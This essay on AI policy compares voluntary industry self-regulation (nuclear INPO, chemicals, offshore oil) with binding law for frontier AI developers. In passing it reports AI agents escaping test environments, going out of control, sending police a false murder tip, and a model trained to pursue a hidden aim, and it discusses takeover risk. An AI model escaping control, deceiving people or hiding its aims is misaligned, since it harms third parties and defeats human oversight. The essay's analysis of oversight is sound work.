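A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company had to show that it had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not have to reach a particular level of emissions. Audits of this type don't always fail, though. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others did. The 2026 White House accord asks auditors to check whether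 an AI company's controls work, which is more useful than checking whether they exist. These audits will help only if the auditors test the controls instead of reading the procedures.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities realised that one operator's mistakes could threaten all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. His account is based on well over a hundred interviews, so it is much better evidence of how INPO changed managers' behaviour than of how many accidents it prevented.

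The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. About a third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant watching staff work and testing operators in a simulator, and several more weeks on preparation and review.

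INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. Competent managers don't want to repeat that experience, and the other chief executives could offer to lend the plant experienced staff. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

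The grades also affected insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged well-rated plants less. The insurer required utilities to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried the second option. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that suspension from membership would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. Since federal rules require operators to insure their plants, suspension could threaten a utility's whole nuclear business, though INPO had never had to suspend a member.

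INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can shut them down. INPO kept its reports on individual plants confidential but alerted the NRC to serious problems. The best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters when the utility's response didn't satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

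#### How much safer did plants become?

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, according to INPO, and workers' collective radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. Over the same period, plants went from producing 63% of their potential output to more than 91%, so safety and profit improved together.

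These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility has belonged to it since the beginning, so researchers can't make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made for the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that some of INPO's inspections lacked rigour and has asked whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial. The system also came close to a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years. INPO later blamed a weak safety culture and told every plant to study the case.

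### Offshore drilling and the delay of a binding rule

The oil industry used voluntary standards to argue against a law. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, Britain began in the early 1990s to require offshore operators to show they had a complete system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published recommended practices for such systems in 1993. When the American regulator later tried to make them compulsory, the institute led the opposition and argued for keeping them voluntary.

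The regulator announced a compulsory version in September 2010, almost two decades after Britain's rule. Five months earlier, the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in American waters.

Nobody can show that an earlier rule would have prevented the explosion. But the oil spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Industry officials also told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could meet. The commission thought an organisation whose main job was lobbying should not also set safety standards. It advised the industry to set up a separate body like INPO, but in 2011 companies created the Center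 for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

### Promises made under threat of regulation

Economists explain both the good and the bad cases by the threat of legislation. A company will promise more when that threat is stronger. Suppose a proposed law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The company's expected loss is $40 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on a voluntary programme that made the law unnecessary. If the chance fell to 5%, it would spend at most $5 million.

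Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and tested it on American data. Companies cut toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which the economists took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. In their model, a voluntary programme can leave everyone better off because nobody has to pay for a political fight. But companies have a reason to do just enough to prevent a law. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Europe and Japan can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes, and that a disaster can have a similar effect.

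Voluntary environmental programmes have produced modest results on average. Darnall and Sides (2008) combined data on more than 30,000 companies in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* and found that participants did not improve more than non-participants. Morgenstern and Pizer (2007) compared programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check* and found small gains, often around 5%. Findings differ even for the same programme. In the US government's 33/50 programme, companies pledged to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Vidovic and colleagues list some studies that credit the programme with large reductions and others that find none.

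The recent history of AI promises fits fairly well with the idea that companies regulate themselves when the government threatens to do it for them. In 2023 the companies made their White House commitments while Congress was discussing AI laws and a sympathetic administration was asking for them. By February 2026 the federal threat had faded, and Anthropic cited the change in American policy when it withdrew its general duty to pause. But competition had also increased, so the weaker threat may not have been the main cause.

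### Testing the AI industry against the conditions

Self-regulation has worked best in schemes with few members, a shared reputation, conduct that others could measure, real sanctions and a credible regulator. The table compares three industries on these conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities in INPO | Chemical companies in Responsible Care | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
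| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010, covering every plant | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies in the 1990s | Six companies in the White House accord, none of them Chinese or European |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Measurable conduct | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses, lost output | Toxic emissions, which companies must report by law | Few agreed measures |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | None in the accord |
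| Credible regulator | The NRC can close a plant | Environmental agencies, with no role in the programme | The EU can withdraw a model from its market; the US task force can only make requests |

Few enough companies develop frontier AI that their chief executives could meet in one room. But INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, covered every competitor, whereas the accord leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. INPO's members also did not have to worry about losing customers to a utility in China.

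**Reputation.** The trade-association codes that Jennifer Nash studied appeared only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe. AI may be becoming one of those industries. After the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of the largest developers endorsed one within hours, although only OpenAI's models had been involved. But an AI company can gain from a competitor's failure in a way that a nuclear utility could not, because customers can switch to a rival after an accident. Anthropic in particular sells itself as the careful alternative. No AI accident has yet had an effect on investment comparable to that of Three Mile Island, which helped to stop the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades.

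Auditors could already count some things at AI companies, such as how often models escape from test environments and how quickly staff respond to alarms, but nobody can yet measure the chance that a new model will resist human control. OpenAI's admission to California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times suggests that companies already have some of the records auditors would need. Nuclear inspectors also had the advantage of fixed sites and a small number of familiar designs. INPO visits a plant every two years, and an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period.

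The largest gap between the nuclear and AI industries in sanctions is insurance. The nuclear insurer could discipline utilities because they couldn't operate without cover. AI developers have no similar duty to insure, and some insurers want to exclude AI risks altogether. Peer pressure would be easier to copy because the accord's signatories already meet regularly and could compare audit results, within the limits of antitrust law.

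The EU's power to take a model off the market comes closest to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant, but the European Commission has never used it and regulates only what happens in Europe. California's fines are probably too small to worry a leading developer. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming well informed but can't impose sanctions.

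### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI companies could afford to copy INPO. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, less than 0.1% of the cash Anthropic reported in its prospectus. INPO also paid salaries comparable to the nuclear industry's, which governments find hard to do. This is a good argument for an industry body, because most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

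Rivalry is the bigger obstacle. When the utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and fear that inspectors borrowed from a rival would learn their methods. The oil spill commission expected the same problem among oil companies, which also use more varied technology than nuclear utilities.

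But competition does not always make companies careless. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete on the electricity market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor earns money only while it runs, so preventing breakdowns also protects the owner's income.

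As in the race model, an AI company can gain by finishing before its rivals, even if it has tested less. Nuclear plant owners didn't gain from being first in this way, because a plant that ran well one year could earn a similar income the next, however well competitors' plants ran.

Both older schemes also developed slowly. INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom nine years after its founding, and the American chemical industry completed its first compulsory audits 23 years after Bhopal. Amodei warned in September 2026 about what AI agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months.

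## Which safety duties should be required by law?

Governments increasingly agree that frontier developers should publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of the remaining disagreement is about who sets the standard, who checks compliance, and who can stop a model that doesn't comply. Some people would leave these decisions to the companies. Others would turn proven voluntary practices into law, create a regulator with the power to block a release, or rely on lawsuits. The bills before Congress combine these approaches.

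### Let the companies police themselves

President Trump justified his December 2025 order against state AI laws by arguing that American developers need freedom from burdensome regulation to beat China. Two months earlier, David Sacks, then his AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. In November 2025, Jensen Huang complained to the Financial Times that American states could produce 50 sets of AI regulations while China subsidised its developers' energy. In a milder piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

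Supporters of self-regulation also expect rules to be out of date by the time they take effect, and some evidence supports this. The European Union had to rework its AI Act hurriedly when generative models appeared. California's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened in the law's first year.

But voluntary rules have changed quickly too, and Zhu found that three quarters of the important changes weakened or removed a commitment. The risk of rules becoming outdated is also a better reason to keep technical details out of a statute than to avoid having a regulator. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, thinks lawmakers can't write perfect rules and freeze them in place, yet he supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, because it relies on independent evaluators who can adapt (Capitol Releases).

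The administration has not relied on self-policing either. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties then asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In October, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of AI agents going out of control, after Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder (Kahn, *Strict liability is gaining traction*, 2026).

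The government can withdraw an order once the danger has passed, while a statute tends to stay. Opponents of new laws could fairly cite this as an advantage of orders, but companies can't plan around criteria they haven't seen.

Competition with China is a good argument against a long American pause but a weak one against outside audits. A developer can continue to train its next model while a regulator reviews a finished one, so a 30-day review would cost it up to 30 days of sales but would not necessarily delay its progress by 30 days. A limit on research compute would slow progress directly. China also requires companies to pass an assessment before they launch many public AI services, although officials there look mainly for prohibited content.

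### Try it voluntarily, then write it into law

The six companies that signed the 2026 accord accepted that turning its steps into law over time might make sense. Anthropic wants to go further and sooner. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the company supported the state laws on published safety practices but argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic wants the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

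Anthropic would apply these duties only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI R&D. It suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models improve and more evaluators become available.

The case for this order is that companies can discover which practices work before a legislature makes them compulsory, as happened with safety frameworks.

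The companies could have too much influence over the law that follows. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

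*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies several provisions that would make these powers hard to use. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. Under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another act to tighten the rules.

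Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented its published framework. But the two differ on evaluators, because the framework calls on governments and industry to set standards for them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

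Anthropic has reasons to want a court involved. In 2026 the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and restricted the export of two of its models. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research, which suggests that lawmakers can learn from companies' experience. But lawmakers should be cautious about letting a company decide how much proof the government needs to act against that company.

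A trial period also needs an end date. American oil companies spent almost two decades defending voluntary standards for offshore safety systems before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Congress could, for example, require outside audits from a fixed date unless every large developer had published one by then. Such a law would give companies a reason to make voluntary audits work, and would also cover developers that never signed the accord.

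### Give a regulator the power to block a model

On 16 September 2026, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. ARI (2026) acknowledges that companies have made progress on voluntary transparency, but argues that it goes only as far as the companies allow. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, compares AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and failed.

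Some supporters also see a commercial benefit. In August, a group of senators told the administration that its voluntary review of new models ultimately needed a basis in statute. They argued that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

A July bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

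A legal power is of little use without people who can apply it. Under one plan, the federal testing centre, CAISI, would assess models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might be able to test models itself faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

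Even a competent regulator with the power to block releases would make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two in every 100 new frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that the regulator's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would block 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. The power would do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model was more than about six times as bad as delaying a safe one. That is easy to believe if the danger is an epidemic and the delay is a month, but much less clear if the danger is a few hacked websites and the delay is a year.

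Officials could also misuse the power by punishing a company that had angered the president or protecting a favoured rival. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a serious concern. Supporters of a statute can reply that even without one, the government already restricts models, as it did in June. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than they have now. This reply is persuasive for a narrow blocking power with those limits, but less so for a broad licensing system that leaves the criteria to officials.

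### Make developers pay for the harm

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* removes that requirement, so the company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

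Strict liability is attractive for AI because a court would not have to decide how much testing was reasonable, which is hard when specialists disagree about which tests work. It would also give the developer a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of, and to consider whether to run a dangerous project at all. In the earlier example of a $10 million test that prevents $20 million in expected harm, a company that had to pay for all the damage would run the test without any official telling it to.

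State lawmakers moved away from this approach after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The incidents of 2026 revived interest in strict liability, and the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that rule had applied in July, Hugging Face would not have had to show that OpenAI was careless.

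The main weakness of strict liability is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million plus $1 billion, or $1.01 billion a year. The company's expected bill is $10 million plus $100 million, or about 11% of that. Strict liability would make the company account for all the harm from the smaller accident but only a tenth of the harm from the larger one.

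Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, has proposed adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In this example, the company would pay an extra $90 billion after the $1 billion accident to make up for the missing $900 million a year. An award 90 times the harm would have little chance in an American court, since the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Compulsory insurance is another option, but insurers may be unwilling to cover a trillion-dollar loss. Smaller companies can run out of money much sooner. Character.AI, which several families have sued over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Kahn notes. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors.

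Kahn adds that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that gives away a model's weights can't monitor or withdraw the copies, so it could remain liable for years for uses it can't stop. A developer that sells access might rather offer its own legal or medical service, where it controls the safeguards and keeps the profit, than take responsibility for what other companies do with its model. Lawmakers could reduce both effects by dividing liability between developers and users, but courts would then have to decide who was in control, which would bring back some of the difficulty strict liability is meant to avoid.

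Liability is most useful when harm can be traced to a company that can pay for it, as with a break-in at another company. A regulator is better suited to disasters that no company could pay for.

### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds Anthropic's draft as Politico published it in October, before the promised revision.

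| Proposal | Who may stop a release | Who evaluates | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan), revised version | The federal government | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced in July; since revised, without its original Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The federal government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced 3 December |
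| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | Evaluators who certify themselves | Overrides state laws on frontier safety and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Never introduced; under revision |

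The two proposals differ most in practice when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the company has approval, while under Anthropic's draft it stays on the market until the government proves its case. Anthropic faced such uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra, and both chose stricter safeguards. If they had not, a court probably would not have accepted the uncertainty as proof that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, but under a licensing system it could have been enough to hold back the model.

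The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on safety standards. It would require models to meet standards that the government sets, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability or what goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They mainly criticize the timetable, under which the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei feared AI agents could take over the internet.

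Federal proposals have quickly changed how they treat state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally letting states regulate how people use AI.

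Trahan's revised version drops that override. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants to let Utah set its own safeguards. Companies would prefer one set of rules, and their concern about conflicting paperwork is reasonable. But if a federal law overrode the states and then went out of date, nobody could fill the gap until Congress acted again.

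The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly addressed the problem of rules becoming outdated. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the evaluators and have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. An official can revise such rules much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the bill defined a critical safety incident much as California does, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either.

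None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump has opposed federal legislation on frontier AI, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Supporters would need many more Republicans than the one who backs the SAFE AI Act, or they would need Trump to change his mind.

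### A required level of spending

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued that at least one third of AI research spending should support safety and ethical use, because safety deserves an effort comparable to the effort to make models more capable. A legally required minimum share would be easy to understand and would apply to every competitor at once, so no company would fall behind by obeying it.

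A company could also easily meet a requirement to spend a third of its research budget on safety by relabeling work it already does. Suppose it spends $100 million on research: $6 million on work that only improves safety, $30 million on work that improves both safety and capability, and $64 million on capability alone. If only the $6 million counts as safety, the company is far short of a third. It could move about $27 million from other research to pure safety work, or keep its other research and raise safety spending from $6 million to $47 million. But it could also count the mixed work as safety and report a share of 36% without changing any of its research. Officials who tried to prevent this would have to judge thousands of projects, and the company would always know more about them than the officials did.

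Even if companies report honestly, a minimum share also rewards expensive safety work over effective safety work. A team that found a cheaper way to monitor agents would have to spend the savings on something else to meet the minimum.

The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on capability research instead. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

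A cap gives companies the opposite incentive, to describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability work would keep a company from escaping the cap by pointing to a project's safety benefits. But projects that advance both safety and capabilities would then have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same limited compute. A company might drop research into how models work, for example, because it used up part of the allowance and brought less immediate benefit than a training experiment.

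#### Who should give up the compute?

Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. His imagined company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If nothing changes, it builds AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months. Some of the danger grows with each month a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, so safety compute protects more when it is used early.

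The policy that takes compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% (or from 25% to 14%), and customers lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of average service. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

Taking compute from capability research slows progress less than proportionally, since half the compute still gives about 71% of the speed. With Gan's growth rates, moving five percentage points from capability research to safety for the whole period would double the safety share and delay the final model by about 18 days. Cutting capability research from 50% to 15% of compute would delay it by about seven months, somewhat less than Dean and Larsen's estimate for their cap.

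Delay causes a second loss in Gan's model. Once the company finishes its final AI model, it no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers, so a later finish makes customers wait longer for those chips. Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the finish. Their share would rise from 45% to 95% if they could use every freed chip, and would stay at 45% if they could use none. In that second case, capability research should also give up some compute for safety.

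The answer also depends on how much compute goes to research at the start. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the better source once it takes more than about 64% of compute, even if customers could use every freed chip. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For that company, the model implies that the compute should come from capability research, the opposite of the result for the imagined company. A law that fixed the source in advance could easily require the wrong one.

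A law could instead require specific practices, such as monitoring every training run in which a model uses tools, or having staff available to stop a run within 30 minutes of an alarm. OpenAI adopted both after the Hugging Face breach. An inspector can check for these practices without deciding whether a project counts as safety research, and companies have a reason to find cheaper ways to carry them out. Such duties would not guarantee enough basic research on alignment, which produces no alarm or log to inspect. Public grants, perhaps funded by a levy on large developers' compute, would support that research while relying less on what companies label as safety work.

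### What evidence could change people's minds?

Opponents of binding rules expect them to slow American companies substantially, while supporters mostly expect a modest delay. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many days each legal duty added to a release. It would also help if companies explained any gaps between the release dates of the same model in Europe and the United States. Delays of a few days would undermine the argument about China, while delays of several months per model would be a good reason to simplify the rules.

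The first audits under the accord will be an early test of self-regulation. Supporters of binding law should become more willing to wait if an auditor finds a serious weakness, the company delays a profitable model to fix it, and the public can read the finding. If the findings stay secret or a company replaces an auditor who criticizes it, supporters of self-regulation should have to explain what would make the next promise more reliable.

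The two sides also disagree about how soon AI could cause a disaster. Another escape that did serious damage would strengthen the case for immediate powers. A year without a disaster would weaken it only slightly, since a disaster with a 10% annual chance doesn't happen in nine years out of ten. Careful measurements of what models can do and how often they escape from tests would be more informative than the absence of a catastrophe.

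The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach will show whether courts can assign liability for what an agent did without instructions. If Hugging Face and other victims could recover their losses under existing rules, supporters of strict liability would have less reason to change the law.

Researchers could test evaluators' abilities by giving them models with planted flaws. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. If CAISI's staff did well on a series of such tests with the access that a law would give them, the objection about government competence would be much weaker.

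A similar experiment could show whether a compute cap is practical. Two auditors would independently classify the same company's research projects. If one put capability research at 64% of compute and the other at 62%, a regulator could probably enforce a cap of 15%. If the second auditor instead put it at 40%, the company's choice of auditor could matter more than the cap.
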